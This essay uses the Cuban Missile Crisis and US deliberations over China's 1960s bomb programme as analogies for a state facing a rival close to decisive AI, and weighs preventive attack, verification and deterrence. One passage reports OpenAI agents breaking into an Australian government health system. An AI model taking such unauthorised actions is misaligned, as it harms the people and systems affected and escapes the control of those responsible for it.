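# The Cuban Missile Crisis as an Analogy for a Rival's Approach to Decisive AI, and Where It Fails

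## The comparison between Cuba in 1962 and a rival close to decisive AI

The Cuban Missile Crisis was a thirteen-day confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union in October 1962. On 16 October President John F. Kennedy learned that an American spy plane had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba, some ninety miles from Florida. He and about fifteen advisers, later known as "ExComm", weighed an air strike, an invasion and a naval blockade. Kennedy chose the blockade, announced it on television on 22 October and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw them in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey.

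Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect a crisis of this kind if one great power finds another close to decisive AI, meaning AI that would give the state holding it an advantage its rivals could not resist or make up. They argue that if AI systems came to design and build their successors with little or no human work, a small lead could widen quickly, because the side with the better system would also have the better researcher. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reasons that such a lead could become a "decisive strategic advantage", a position in which one state militarily outmatches all its competitors. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability in every field that matters strategically.) Delaney doubts that a rival's promise not to abuse this position would bind it once it no longer had to fear outside pressure, so even a rival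 with mild intentions might look dangerous.

The size of the advantage is much less clear. Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, from *Situational Awareness*, compared a lead of one to three years in superintelligence with the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, when the coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. The comparison shows that a technological lead can be decisive without making its holder all-powerful. But China and Russia have nuclear weapons, which Iraq did not. Delaney thinks that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disarm a nuclear power, because operators can cut nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and an attack that missed a few dozen warheads would leave the victim able to retaliate.

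Governments may act on the fear that a rival is close to decisive AI before anyone settles that argument. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), writing for OpenAI, interviewed senior national security leaders and found enough technical uncertainty for people to hold incompatible views of how AI will change security. One government might see a commercial product where another sees a threat to its survival.

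### Who draws the comparison, and for what

The most direct use of the analogy concerns the willingness to risk war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue against an American race to superintelligence, partly because it could provoke a preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. They first give reasons to doubt that this would happen. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not be enough to eliminate a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed state over activity that looks harmless. Still, they think states might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in 1962, to deny a rival a decisive advantage. They consider this especially likely if it were evident that the rival's leading AIs were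 rapidly improving themselves. The argument depends mostly on this being evident. In October 1962, photographs made the danger evident to ExComm within a morning, and the argument about AI requires evidence that would do the same.

Others draw on 1962 mainly for how quickly the crisis moved. They argue that a president who became alarmed about superintelligence would have days or weeks to act, with a handful of advisers and poor information. There would be no time for anything like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took about three years to negotiate and two more to enter into force. The government would have to improvise with the satellites, spies, inspectors and export records it already had, so they advise preparing a rough interim deal with China in advance. This use of the analogy survives most of the objections to the other one, because a crisis can be short and confused whether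 or not there is something to remove at the end, as there was in Cuba.

Siobhan Kennedy's report for Channel 4 News, *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* (2026), concerns accidents much more than a rival's approach to decisive AI. Kennedy wrote that "many are drawing parallels" with 1962 after the disclosure that OpenAI's AI agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, had broken into an Australian government health system in June 2026. The Australian government learned of the break-in only in September. Zilan Qian of the think tank GovAI asked Kennedy what would happen if an American agent next hacked a Chinese website, and how Washington would persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered it. American and Chinese officials have discussed a notification system for such incidents. The danger in this version of the analogy is a misread event, and the useful precedent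 is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the crisis.

In a Hoover Institution paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) likens the present to the eve of 1962 and foresees a "Taiwan Semiconductor Crisis". Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, which supply compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Ferguson calls Beijing's insecurity rational because China lags behind the United States in such chips and in the performance of its best models, and the White House has declared a strategy of global AI dominance. He thinks China might respond by asserting control over Taiwan, perhaps at first only by claiming the right to collect customs duties there. He wants arms control before that happens. His version fits Cuba better than the others do because it moves the dispute from AI models to the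 factories that make their chips, and so involves an island, ships and a visible act of defiance.

The analogy also gives reason for pessimism, because an AI crisis might be harder to calm than the one in 1962. Stopping AI development in a way others can check is much harder than removing missiles from Cuba. Two small survey experiments in the United States, with 39 and 40 participants, tested whether thinking about such dangers makes people more supportive of international cooperation. One exercise led participants to ask whom they would trust with sole control of superintelligence. The other cast them as president after a Chinese AI breakthrough and asked whether they would authorise a pre-emptive strike. Neither exercise significantly changed attitudes to cooperation. In the crisis scenario, 90% of conservatives and 20% of liberals authorised the strike.

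That split is striking, but it comes from about 40 people divided between two political camps, so a few different answers would change it considerably. The finding on cooperation is weak for other reasons. Agreement that no single country should have sole control of superintelligence averaged above 6 on a 7-point scale, which left little room for it to rise, and people might agree as readily that no single country should have sole control of anything. The imaginary presidents in the scenario also knew that the breakthrough had happened, which a real president might not.

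### Four contrasts and two questions

Soviet missiles in Cuba and AI progress differ in four ways that bear on what a frightened government could do.

- Missiles are large objects that a camera can record. AI, as Rendall and colleagues put it, "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could study the same evidence, disagree about who was ahead, and each go into a confrontation expecting to win.
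- A missile site is a discrete thing, and analysts can count sites and judge how nearly ready each one is. AI improves by increments. Delaney stresses that superintelligence has no threshold at which a week's head start hands over supremacy; what matters is the gap between the two sides, and that can widen a little every month.
- The Soviet Union had put its missiles in another country. Khrushchev could bring them home and lose nothing on Soviet soil. The leading American and Chinese developers do much of their work in data centres at home, so a physical attack on them would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power.
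- A nuclear missile has one purpose. AI is dual-use, serving civilian and military ends with the same chips and the same models. A state that gave up its most advanced AI would give up medicine, software and economic growth along with whatever threatened its neighbours, and it could always describe the work as peaceful.

These contrasts suggest two questions to ask of any case, historical or new. The first is whether leaders had a trigger, meaning an observable event that they treated as the reason to act. Poor visibility and gradual progress both make a trigger hard to find. The second is whether they had a reversal, meaning that the rival's advance was gone, others could verify this, and it could not return quickly. Damage alone is not enough. A rival is more reluctant to accept a reversal when the work is on its own soil or has civilian uses. Reversal is also difficult with AI because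 a trained model is a file of numbers, the model weights, that anyone who holds it can copy, so copies elsewhere can survive the destruction of a data centre.

The two questions are separate. A government might know for certain that a rival was close and still be unable to stop it. It might also be very capable of sabotage but never reach a point when using it seemed justified.

### When acting would pay

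A simple rule shows how the two questions combine. It is an illustration, and no government is known to decide this way. Let p be the chance that the rival really is close to decisive AI, q the chance that acting stops it, L the loss if the rival succeeds, and C the expected cost of acting. A government that does nothing expects to lose p × L. A government that acts expects to lose p × (1 − q) × L, because the action may fail, and pays C as well. Acting is the better choice only if

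p × q × L > C.

A trigger raises p, and the prospect of a reversal raises q. Because the rule multiplies them, a low value for either one lowers the left side. In an invented example, a leader with good photographs and an exposed target might put p at 0.9 and q at 0.8. The product is 0.72, so acting is worthwhile if the feared loss is more than about 1.4 times the cost. With ambiguous reports about a programme spread over a rival's own territory, p might be 0.3 and q 0.4. The product falls to 0.12, and the loss has to be more than eight times the cost.

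Acting against a nuclear power may start a nuclear war, so C can include a catastrophe of the same order as L. This weakens the argument that L has no limit, and that any chance of preventing permanent subjugation, however small, therefore justifies acting. The argument would work if C included only ordinary losses, such as money or diplomatic isolation. But if W is the loss from a nuclear war and r is the added chance that acting causes one, C is at least r × W. If a leader regards subjugation and nuclear war as equally bad, L and W cancel, and acting is worthwhile only if p × q is greater than r. In the second example above, acting stops making sense once it adds more than a 12% chance of nuclear war. For a leader who thinks nuclear war is twice as bad as domination by a rival, the limit is 6%. Treating both losses as infinite leaves the comparison undecided, because there is then an infinite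 quantity on each side. The decision has to rest on the probabilities, which are the hardest part to estimate for AI.

(High values of p and q did not make it safe to act in 1962. The loss from leaving the missiles in place was far smaller than the loss from a nuclear war, so President Kennedy had good reason to tolerate only a small r.)

The rule leaves out the option of waiting. As evidence accumulates, a leader may become surer of p while q falls because the rival has copied its models or moved its chips underground. By the time a government is confident enough to act, acting may no longer be useful.

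Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of the research organisation RAND offer a fuller framework in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They ask whether the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, could tempt states into preventive war. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes their four variables: the character of the expected shift in the balance of power, the effectiveness of preventive strategies, the costs of those strategies, and how inevitable leaders believe conflict with the rival to be. Effectiveness corresponds to q and costs to C. L depends largely on the expected shift and the belief about conflict. The belief matters because a strong rival that leaves its neighbours alone inflicts a smaller loss than one that makes extreme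 demands.

Their framework gives more weight to leaders' beliefs than the rule does. They judge an attack most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if those leaders also expect the change to be fast and the first mover's lead to last. Even then, leaders would have to believe that they could use force without setting off what the two researchers call "a general war that could guarantee the same fate", which is again the problem of C.

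Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. In 1962 the United States was well ahead in long-range nuclear weapons, and the missiles in Cuba would have narrowed its lead. If the crisis is a guide at all, it is therefore a better guide to how a leader would protect an advantage than to how a laggard would try to stop a rival from gaining one.

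Much of the debate about AI concerns the state that is behind. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is a proposed form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Delaney breaks the case for it into steps, with the United States ahead and China threatening sabotage, and gives rough odds for each: 70% that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone built superintelligence, 60% that it would then act effectively, and 60% that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The product is about 25%. The odds are personal judgments, and treating the steps as independent is generous, since Delaney notes that China would be less likely to act if it expected the Americans to escalate. He also sets a modest standard for effective action, a delay of at least six months to American AI development, whereas Khrushchev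 removed his missiles from Cuba.

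## Cuba, 1962: the photographs, the declared line and the withdrawal

President Kennedy warned the Soviet Union against placing offensive missiles in Cuba six weeks before he saw photographs of them there. At the end of August 1962, an American U-2 spy plane found Soviet anti-aircraft missiles on the island. Congressional elections were due in November, and Republicans were demanding that Kennedy act. In his *Statement on Cuba* (1962), issued on 4 September, he acknowledged the anti-aircraft missiles, several torpedo boats carrying missiles with a range of 15 miles, and about 3,500 Soviet technicians. He said there was no evidence of Soviet bases, organised combat units or "offensive ground-to-ground missiles", but warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if that changed.

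In *The President's News Conference* of 13 September 1962, Kennedy made the threat firmer, saying that if Cuba became "an offensive military base of significant capacity for the Soviet Union", the United States would do whatever was necessary to protect itself. This and his earlier statement amounted to a red line, a limit announced in advance with a threat attached to crossing it.

Reporters immediately saw the weak point in this line. One asked Kennedy when a build-up would stop being defensive, and whether that would take an overt act. Another asked whether he had set himself any rule for deciding. He mentioned missiles and bases, but otherwise said the government would make a military judgment as new information came in. The line was therefore firm about long-range missiles but vague about almost everything else.

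The declared line also came too late to deter anyone. Soviet leaders had approved the deployment in June, according to military documents that the National Security Archive (2013), a research institute in Washington, published in English. On 7 September, three days after Kennedy's first warning, Khrushchev added more short-range nuclear weapons to the plan. The warnings did give Kennedy a public standard to cite later. In his radio and television address of 22 October, Kennedy (1962) cited both warnings and quoted a Soviet assurance of 11 September that the arms were "designed exclusively for defensive purposes". But the warnings also limited his options. On the evening of 16 October he told his advisers that he should have said in September that the United States did not care about missiles in Cuba. Having said the opposite, he thought that doing nothing would only increase the danger.

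### Five weeks of poor coverage

For most of the time between the warnings and the discovery, American planes avoided the part of Cuba where the missiles were. Holland (2005), in *The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*, traces this to a meeting on 10 September. The anti-aircraft missiles in Cuba were the type that had brought down a U-2 over the Soviet Union in 1960. Another U-2 had just strayed into Soviet airspace, and a third had been lost over China the day before the meeting. Secretary of State Dean Rusk and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, feared an incident that would force the president to act. They replaced a long flight across the island with four short ones, two over international waters and two over small areas of central and eastern Cuba. The CIA cancelled any flight when forecasters expected more than 25% cloud, and it was hurricane season, so the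 four flights took until 7 October to complete.

Recognisable missile equipment had meanwhile reached San Cristóbal, in western Cuba, on 17 or 18 September. The CIA's director, John McCone, had suspected since August that such missiles were coming, but most specialists on the Soviet Union thought that Khrushchev would not take the risk. On 4 October McCone told a White House committee that no plane had covered western Cuba for over a month. Five days later the committee allowed one quick flight there, although a CIA officer put the odds of losing a U-2 over Cuba at one in six. A Cuban agent had reported "very secret and important work" near San Cristóbal, so the planners routed the flight over that area.

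The missiles were about as visible as a weapon can be, but the United States took almost a month to detect them because its leaders reasonably feared provoking a crisis. Leaders who most want to avoid a confrontation may be reluctant to collect the evidence they need to know whether they are in one.

### From film to trigger

On 14 October Major Richard Heyser flew over western Cuba and took 928 photographs in six minutes. The film reached the CIA's photographic centre the next morning, and shortly before four in the afternoon an analyst announced that there were medium-range ballistic missiles in Cuba. The analysts recognised the missiles chiefly by their length, comparing the long shapes on the trailers with what they knew of Soviet missiles from parades in Moscow and from technical manuals supplied by Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West. They also had earlier pictures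 to compare, and those of 29 August in the National Security Archive's *Photo Gallery* show no construction at San Cristóbal.

Heitchue (2022) notes that Soviet troops made no attempt to hide the sites from above, though their commanders knew about the U-2 and its cameras. The operation's secrecy had been highly effective until then. A more careful rival would have left the analysts with a weaker case, even for objects of this size.

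Bundy told Kennedy about the missiles at 8:45 on the morning of 16 October, and the president's advisers met three hours later. In the transcript published by the John F. Kennedy Library, they move quickly from the evidence to the choice between a sudden air strike and a slower build-up of pressure. They had much more trouble settling whether the missiles were ready to fire. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara insisted that any strike had to come before the missiles became operational, because he could not promise to destroy them all before a crew launched one. Rusk doubted that this was critical, since a Soviet launch would mean general nuclear war. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted more photographs so that he could hit every missile at once, but he did not expect ever to know enough about their readiness to time the strike perfectly.

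Two days later, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume XI*, the CIA reported that the mobile medium-range missiles were already operational and that fixed sites for longer-range missiles would be operational by December. A Soviet commander later reported that his division could have fired from all 24 of its launchers on 27 October. Holland argues that if the missiles had been discovered a week to ten days later, analysts would have judged some of them ready as soon as they found them, and Kennedy might have acted less patiently or settled for less. The CIA's report suggests an even smaller margin of time, since on the estimates then available a strike that met McNamara's condition was possible for about two days.

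On 25 October the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations, Valerian Zorin, would not tell the Security Council whether the missiles existed, and his American counterpart, Adlai Stevenson, displayed enlarged prints of the photographs on easels in the chamber. Other governments could now see the evidence, though most of it consisted of clearings, tents and trailers, and they needed American experts to interpret it. Holland credits the quick support of allies mainly to Kennedy's restraint in the face of an open deception. Even so, the photographs served as public evidence, which a secret report could not have done.

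### What the photographs missed

The photographs established that missiles were in Cuba, but they were a poor guide to the rest of the Soviet force. The table compares American estimates, most of them collected in *The Missiles of November, December, January, February* (Coleman, 2007), with the figures that emerged later, largely from Soviet sources.

| Soviet forces in Cuba | What American officials saw or estimated | What later evidence showed |
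|---|---|---|
| Medium-range missiles | 33 photographed | 42 |
| Nuclear warheads for those missiles | Assumed present, never located | 36 |
| Short-range nuclear weapons | Some launchers photographed, no warheads detected | 98 warheads: 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for Luna rockets and 6 bombs |
| Soviet troops | 3,500 technicians on 4 September; 17,000 at the peak, later revised to 22,000 | More than 42,000 |

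The missing warheads mattered most to the decision about an air strike. McNamara said on 16 October that he would strongly advise against attacking if he saw a warhead beside a launcher able to fire it. He also thought it conceivable that the warheads had not yet arrived. Bundy replied that the missiles would be no less offensive if they were a bluff, because the United States could not have proof either way. Kennedy asked repeatedly where the warheads were. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Photographs That Prevented World War III*, by the second week of the crisis analysts had wrongly concluded that they were at a guarded facility near the port of Mariel.

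The short-range weapons endangered any invasion. The cruise missiles had a range of about 110 miles, and their targets included the American naval base at Guantánamo. Analysts saw them but mistook them for coastal-defence missiles with conventional warheads. The Luna, which Americans called the Frog, was a battlefield rocket that could carry a conventional or nuclear warhead. A low-flying plane photographed a Luna launcher on 25 October.

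Historians disagree about how much of this Washington understood. McNamara later said, "We never in the world believed he had tactical nuclear weapons", meaning weapons for use on the battlefield. The National Security Archive agrees that American planners discounted the possibility, but Coleman thinks they treated it as a known risk. Kennedy's advisers learned of the Luna on 26 October, and Admiral Robert Dennison, who was planning the invasion, then asked for his own tactical nuclear weapons in case he needed to retaliate. His superiors let him take launchers that could fire them but withheld the warheads.

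Coleman is persuasive about the Lunas, since an admiral would not ask for nuclear weapons to answer a threat he had dismissed. His argument does not cover the cruise missiles, which accounted for 80 of the 98 warheads and which nobody in Washington had recognised as nuclear.

Whether Soviet officers would have used these weapons is also uncertain. A Soviet general said in 1992 that commanders had received oral permission to fire them at an American landing. The written order remained unsigned, and on 27 October Moscow forbade any use without its approval. The Archive nevertheless judges it very likely that the troops would have fired them in a first salvo. The troops certainly had the means, so an adviser who recommended invasion based on the photographs was greatly underestimating the harm from acting, which is C in the earlier decision rule.

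### The argument over "offensive"

Kennedy had drawn his line between offensive and defensive weapons, and the Soviet Union never publicly agreed that its missiles were offensive. Khrushchev wrote to him on 26 October that the two governments defined such weapons differently. Coleman regards this as more than wordplay, because Soviet doctrine classified a weapon by its role, while Western planners went by its range and explosive power. But Khrushchev himself privately called the missiles offensive. Some Americans rejected the distinction, including Senator Kenneth Keating, one of Kennedy's most persistent critics, who said that whether a weapon was offensive depended on which way it was pointing.

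On 28 October Khrushchev promised to remove the "arms which you described as offensive". Officials in Washington assumed he meant everything listed in their naval quarantine proclamation of 23 October, which included bombers and all surface-to-surface missiles. Meanwhile, Soviet troops in Cuba kept uncrating Il-28s, light jet bombers that could carry nuclear bombs. Khrushchev said the demand to remove them was new.

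The American position was not much steadier. Intelligence analysts had written in a 19 September estimate that light bombers, submarines and more short-range missiles could still count as defensive. In November Kennedy was reluctant to hold up the settlement over the Il-28 light bombers, and several advisers had to persuade him to insist on their removal. "I don't think we could live with the American public if they weren't", McNamara said of including the bombers in the deal.

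At a meeting on 7 November, Assistant Secretary of Defense Paul Nitze pointed out that the Lunas were surface-to-surface missiles and so belonged on the list. McNamara answered that "we didn't mean the FROGs", the American name for the Lunas, and the group let them stay in Cuba. There was some military logic in treating them differently from the bombers, which could reach Florida while the Lunas could not, but nobody had announced a line based on range. By November, "offensive" covered the weapons that Kennedy's advisers thought they had to get out of Cuba and could get out without reopening the crisis.

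### Counting the missiles out

Khrushchev began the withdrawal on 28 October with a message that, as the State Department quoted it, announced an order to dismantle the weapons, crate them and return them to the Soviet Union. He also accepted United Nations inspection. Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, was furious that Khrushchev had made the deal without him and refused to let inspectors onto the island.

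The two governments had to improvise. On 4 November the Soviet negotiator, Vasily Kuznetsov, offered to let Americans verify all 42 missiles at sea. Soviet ships carried the missiles home on deck, and American naval vessels came alongside to count and photograph them. On 8 November Kuznetsov said that all 42 had left Cuba. In *The President's News Conference* of 20 November 1962, Kennedy announced that inspection at sea had confirmed the number of missiles the Soviet Union had declared, and that this number "closely corresponded to our own information".

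The Soviet Union declared 42 missiles in Cuba, but American planes had photographed only 33. The inspection at sea compared the number of missiles the Soviet Union took out with the number it said it had brought in. If it had brought 50 and hidden eight, the count would have been the same. Cuban exiles claimed that there had been at least 80 missiles and that dozens remained in caves, and officials could not prove them wrong. On 1 November, Rusk wondered whether the withdrawal might be "a gigantic hoax". In February 1963, McNamara was still trying to end the rumours, and he gave a televised briefing that used dozens of surveillance photographs.

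The United States had better grounds for confidence than the count itself. Aerial photographs showed that Soviet troops had bulldozed the launch sites, and anyone who wanted to use a hidden missile would probably have had to bring it into the open with its launcher and crew. Both checks depended on continued flights, and Castro threatened to shoot at the planes. McCone warned that the anti-aircraft missiles still in Cuba could be used to stop American surveillance while the Soviet Union brought the larger missiles back. On 21 November Kennedy gave up his demand for inspection on the ground but kept the planes flying.

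The Il-28 bombers took longer. On 12 November Khrushchev gave his "gentleman's word" that he would remove them, though not at once, and two days later he said that 30 days was too short. American negotiators threatened a harsher and longer quarantine. On 20 November he agreed to remove the bombers within a month and to let Americans count them as they left, and Kennedy lifted the quarantine the same day.

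### The last warheads

This procedure did not cover the nuclear warheads. Those for the medium-range missiles probably left in early November on the *Aleksandrovsk*. The Soviet Union at first meant to leave the other 98 warheads behind. Its troops had unloaded short-range warheads from the same ship on the nights of 26, 27 and 28 October, and were still doing so when Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. Early in November his envoy Anastas Mikoyan told the Cubans they would keep every weapon not covered by the letters to Kennedy. On 13 November he assured Castro that "even with ground inspections, it is practically impossible to find the warheads".

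Soviet officials told the Americans that no nuclear weapons remained in Cuba. Kuznetsov said this on 13, 15 and 18 November, and Khrushchev repeated it to Kennedy on 20 November. Kennedy passed the assurance on to reporters that day as a Soviet statement. The assurance was false, and the United States had no way to find out.

The Soviet Union withdrew the warheads because of a quarrel with Castro. He had ordered his gunners to fire on American planes, and his foreign minister had told Cuba's representative at the United Nations that the country should keep its tactical nuclear weapons. Mikoyan concluded that Moscow could not control Castro. On 22 November he told Castro that an unpublished Soviet law, which he had most likely invented, forbade the transfer of nuclear weapons to other countries. Castro begged to keep the weapons and pointed out that the Americans did not know they were there.

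Soviet troops began moving the warheads to Mariel on 25 November, and the cargo ship *Arkhangelsk* sailed with all 98 on 1 December. Coleman (2007) could date the departure only to December; the exact day comes from Soviet documents published in 2013. Nuclear warheads had been in Cuba for 59 days, and American intelligence had detected none there.

This history weakens the inference that pressure from a determined opponent produced a complete withdrawal in 1962. Pressure removed the missiles and bombers, which Americans could see and name. Kennedy had also demanded the removal of the nuclear warheads, but he could neither locate them nor tell whether Khrushchev had complied. If Castro had alarmed Moscow less, he might well have kept them.

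Other Soviet forces stayed in Cuba openly. Kennedy's advisers decided to make no further concessions to get the Lunas, some 500 anti-aircraft missiles, 150 coastal-defence missiles or thousands of troops removed. Some Luna equipment left in January 1963. In mid-1963 the CIA still estimated the Soviet force at 12,000 to 13,000 men, though it had found no sign that the long-range missiles were coming back.

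### The terms

Kennedy weakened the American promise not to invade Cuba after he made it. His letter of 27 October had made the promise conditional on proper verification, which Castro refused to allow, so the condition was never met. On 20 November Kennedy said only that there would be "peace in the Caribbean" if offensive weapons left and stayed out under adequate verification, and if Cuba did not export aggression. Privately, he wanted to keep the right to invade in case of a civil war. He told his advisers on 29 November that he would rather leave the Soviet units in Cuba than give Castro a formal guarantee. In 1963 he approved new covert operations to weaken Castro's government.

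The New York talks produced no treaty or other agreed text. The two governments ended them with a joint letter to the UN Secretary-General admitting that they could not settle their differences. The Wilson Center treats a meeting between Kennedy and Kuznetsov on 9 January 1963 as the effective end of the negotiations.

The other American concession was firmer, but secret. The United States had agreed in 1959 to station fifteen nuclear-armed Jupiter missiles in Turkey (Chang and Kornbluh 1998). On 27 October the president's brother, Attorney General Robert Kennedy, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that there could be no formal exchange because the missiles were a matter for NATO, which would not act under threat. Then, on the president's instruction, he added that the missiles would be gone in four or five months. He crossed out this assurance in his written report of the meeting.

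### What was clear, and what secrecy tidied up

Two of the Kennedy administration's secrets made the crisis look simpler than it had been. Officials hid the gap in the U-2 flights, so the discovery seemed to have come as early as it reasonably could. They also hid the promise about Turkey, so the United States seemed to have conceded almost nothing for the Soviet withdrawal. The promise remained an unconfirmed rumour for nearly three decades. People began drawing lessons from this version of the crisis at once. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @60* (2022) includes a Pentagon study whose writers did not know about the missile exchange and so reached the wrong conclusions.

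The crisis was in some respects as clear as people remember. By the afternoon of 15 October American analysts knew that the Soviet Union had put medium-range missiles in Cuba, and no later evidence has cast doubt on that finding. Kennedy had said in advance that he would not accept such missiles. They left within two weeks of Khrushchev's promise and did not return, so for those 42 missiles alone, Kennedy had a clear trigger and a nearly clean reversal.

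Kennedy knew less about the Soviet nuclear force in Cuba as a whole than about the missiles themselves. He did not know when the missiles would be ready, where their warheads were or what else could have fired on an invading army. He accepted a Soviet figure for the number of missiles and a false Soviet assurance about the warheads.

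## China's atomic bomb, 1961 to 1964: a rival programme on its own soil

Less than three months after the Cuban crisis, President Kennedy and his advisers were considering how to stop China from building an atomic bomb. Burr and Richelson recount in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000) that on 10 January 1963 McGeorge Bundy told CIA director McCone that Cuba and the Chinese programme were the two issues foremost in the president's mind. Kennedy feared that a nuclear-armed China would be "intolerable" and wanted to be ready to act unless the Chinese gave up the programme. Bundy, McCone, Rusk and McNamara, who had all advised Kennedy on Cuba, met in September 1964 under President Lyndon Johnson to decide what to do about China's programme, and they let the bomb test go ahead.

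Mao Zedong had started the programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. The Soviet Union helped at first, but relations worsened and it had withdrawn most of its help by 1960. It never delivered the sample bomb it had promised.

### What the cameras showed

American planes and satellites photographed most of the important Chinese sites, but analysts misunderstood several. Pilots from the Nationalist government on Taiwan flew U-2s over the mainland for the CIA. Corona, the main American series of spy satellites, completed 24 successful missions between January 1961 and June 1963. One of these satellites photographed Lop Nur, the future test site in western China, in December 1961, but nobody in Washington recognised what it was.

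The most serious mistake was about the bomb's material. A bomb needs either plutonium, which is made in a reactor, or uranium enriched until about 90% of it is the rare form uranium-235. American analysts expected plutonium, because every earlier nuclear power had started with it and because enriching uranium is laborious. In March 1963 a U-2 photographed a heavily guarded complex at Baotou that processed uranium. It resembled a French plutonium plant, and the analysts mistook it for a plutonium reactor.

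Meanwhile, American officials underrated the plant China was building at Lanzhou to enrich uranium. They estimated that the building had room for about 1,800 of the 4,000 compressor stages needed for weapons-grade material. Taiwan's intelligence services believed that Lanzhou was active in 1963, but nobody in Washington seems to have taken this seriously. The plant produced its first satisfactory bomb material in January 1964. Analysts had to infer what the machines at Lanzhou could do from the outside of the building, whereas in Cuba they could identify a missile by its length.

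The mistake about the material also distorted estimates of when China would test. The forecasts below come from Burr and Richelson's study and from the documents they published in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (2001).

| Date of forecast | When American analysts expected the first test |
|---|---|
| December 1960 | Most probably 1963 |
| February 1961 (Air Force only) | Possibly late 1961 |
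| April 1962 | Probably after 1963, perhaps by several years |
| July 1963 | Early 1964 at the soonest, or late 1964 or 1965 with normal difficulties; at any time if China had a second reactor |
| 26 August 1964 | After the end of 1964 |
| 15 October 1964 | Within six to eight months, and possibly at any time |

China tested its bomb on 16 October 1964.

The August forecast was wrong even though the photographs behind it were good. They showed a tower and instrument sites at Lop Nur, and analysts judged that the site could be ready in two months. The analysts noticed that it would be odd to prepare a site without a bomb nearly ready, but they discounted the tower as a sign of an imminent test because they were convinced that China did not yet have enough plutonium. Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, thought nobody would build such a tower unless a test was close. He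 had also seen a report that Chinese premier Zhou Enlai had told Mali's president to expect a test in October. According to Burr, in *The United States, China, and the Bomb*, Whiting persuaded Rusk to announce on 29 September that a test might come soon.

### Plans for an attack, and the approach to Khrushchev

Kennedy's officials started looking for ways to stop the programme well before they understood it. The immediate aim was to make China sign a ban on nuclear tests. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed measures ranging from propaganda to a tactical nuclear weapon, including sabotage, a blockade, air strikes and a South Korean invasion of North Korea to put pressure on China's border. Although General Curtis LeMay had argued for bombing Cuba the previous October, he called it "unrealistic to use overt military force" against China, because he saw no guarantee that China would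 keep a promise made under force.

In July William Bundy, a Pentagon official and McGeorge's brother, asked for a plan for a conventional air attack. The chiefs finished one in December. It required many sorties, which is probably why they also proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same sites.

Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, offered commandos instead. When he visited Washington in September 1963, Kennedy asked him whether planes could carry 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou without being shot down. Kennedy did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 landing in Cuba, which he described as "based more on hope than on realistic appraisals". McCone and Chiang still agreed to set up a group to study raids on the nuclear sites.

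Soviet help would have made most of these plans more attractive, and the chiefs thought it might determine whether China escalated or gave in. At a White House meeting in June 1963, William Foster, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said that with Soviet cooperation the Chinese could be handled, even if it took an "accidental drop" on their facilities. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr 2014) includes the diary entry that records his remark.

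The following month Kennedy sent W. Averell Harriman to Moscow to negotiate a treaty limiting nuclear tests. He told Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would take action against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. He said nuclear weapons would make China "more restrained", and that countries without them shouted the loudest. A Chinese delegation had just broken off bitter talks with the Soviet leadership in Moscow, and Khrushchev could hardly be seen plotting with the Americans against another communist state.

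Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had a military strike in mind. McGeorge Bundy later dismissed the discussions as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". Burr and Richelson's documents show that he was wrong about the planning, because the Joint Chiefs did produce an attack plan, but it remains unclear what Kennedy would have done with it.

### The case against attacking

No civilian official had analysed in detail what an attack would achieve until early 1964, when Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department, did so with help from the CIA and the Pentagon. In *The Bases for Direct Action Against Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities* (1964), he concluded that a Chinese bomb did not matter enough to justify "great political costs or high military risks". He had argued in an earlier study that Chinese leaders would stay cautious and value the bomb mainly as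 protection against attack, because the United States could devastate China and China could not do the same in return.

He also doubted that an attack would work. At best it would shut down the known plants for four or five years. Two other areas might contain plutonium facilities, and reactors were small enough for photographic analysts to miss. For a more lasting effect, the United States would have to destroy the research laboratories, which analysts could not identify from photographs, and probably kill the scientists and engineers. A hundred commandos might damage a plant but could not destroy it. China might then make superficial repairs, so that analysts could not tell from aerial photographs whether a reactor still worked.

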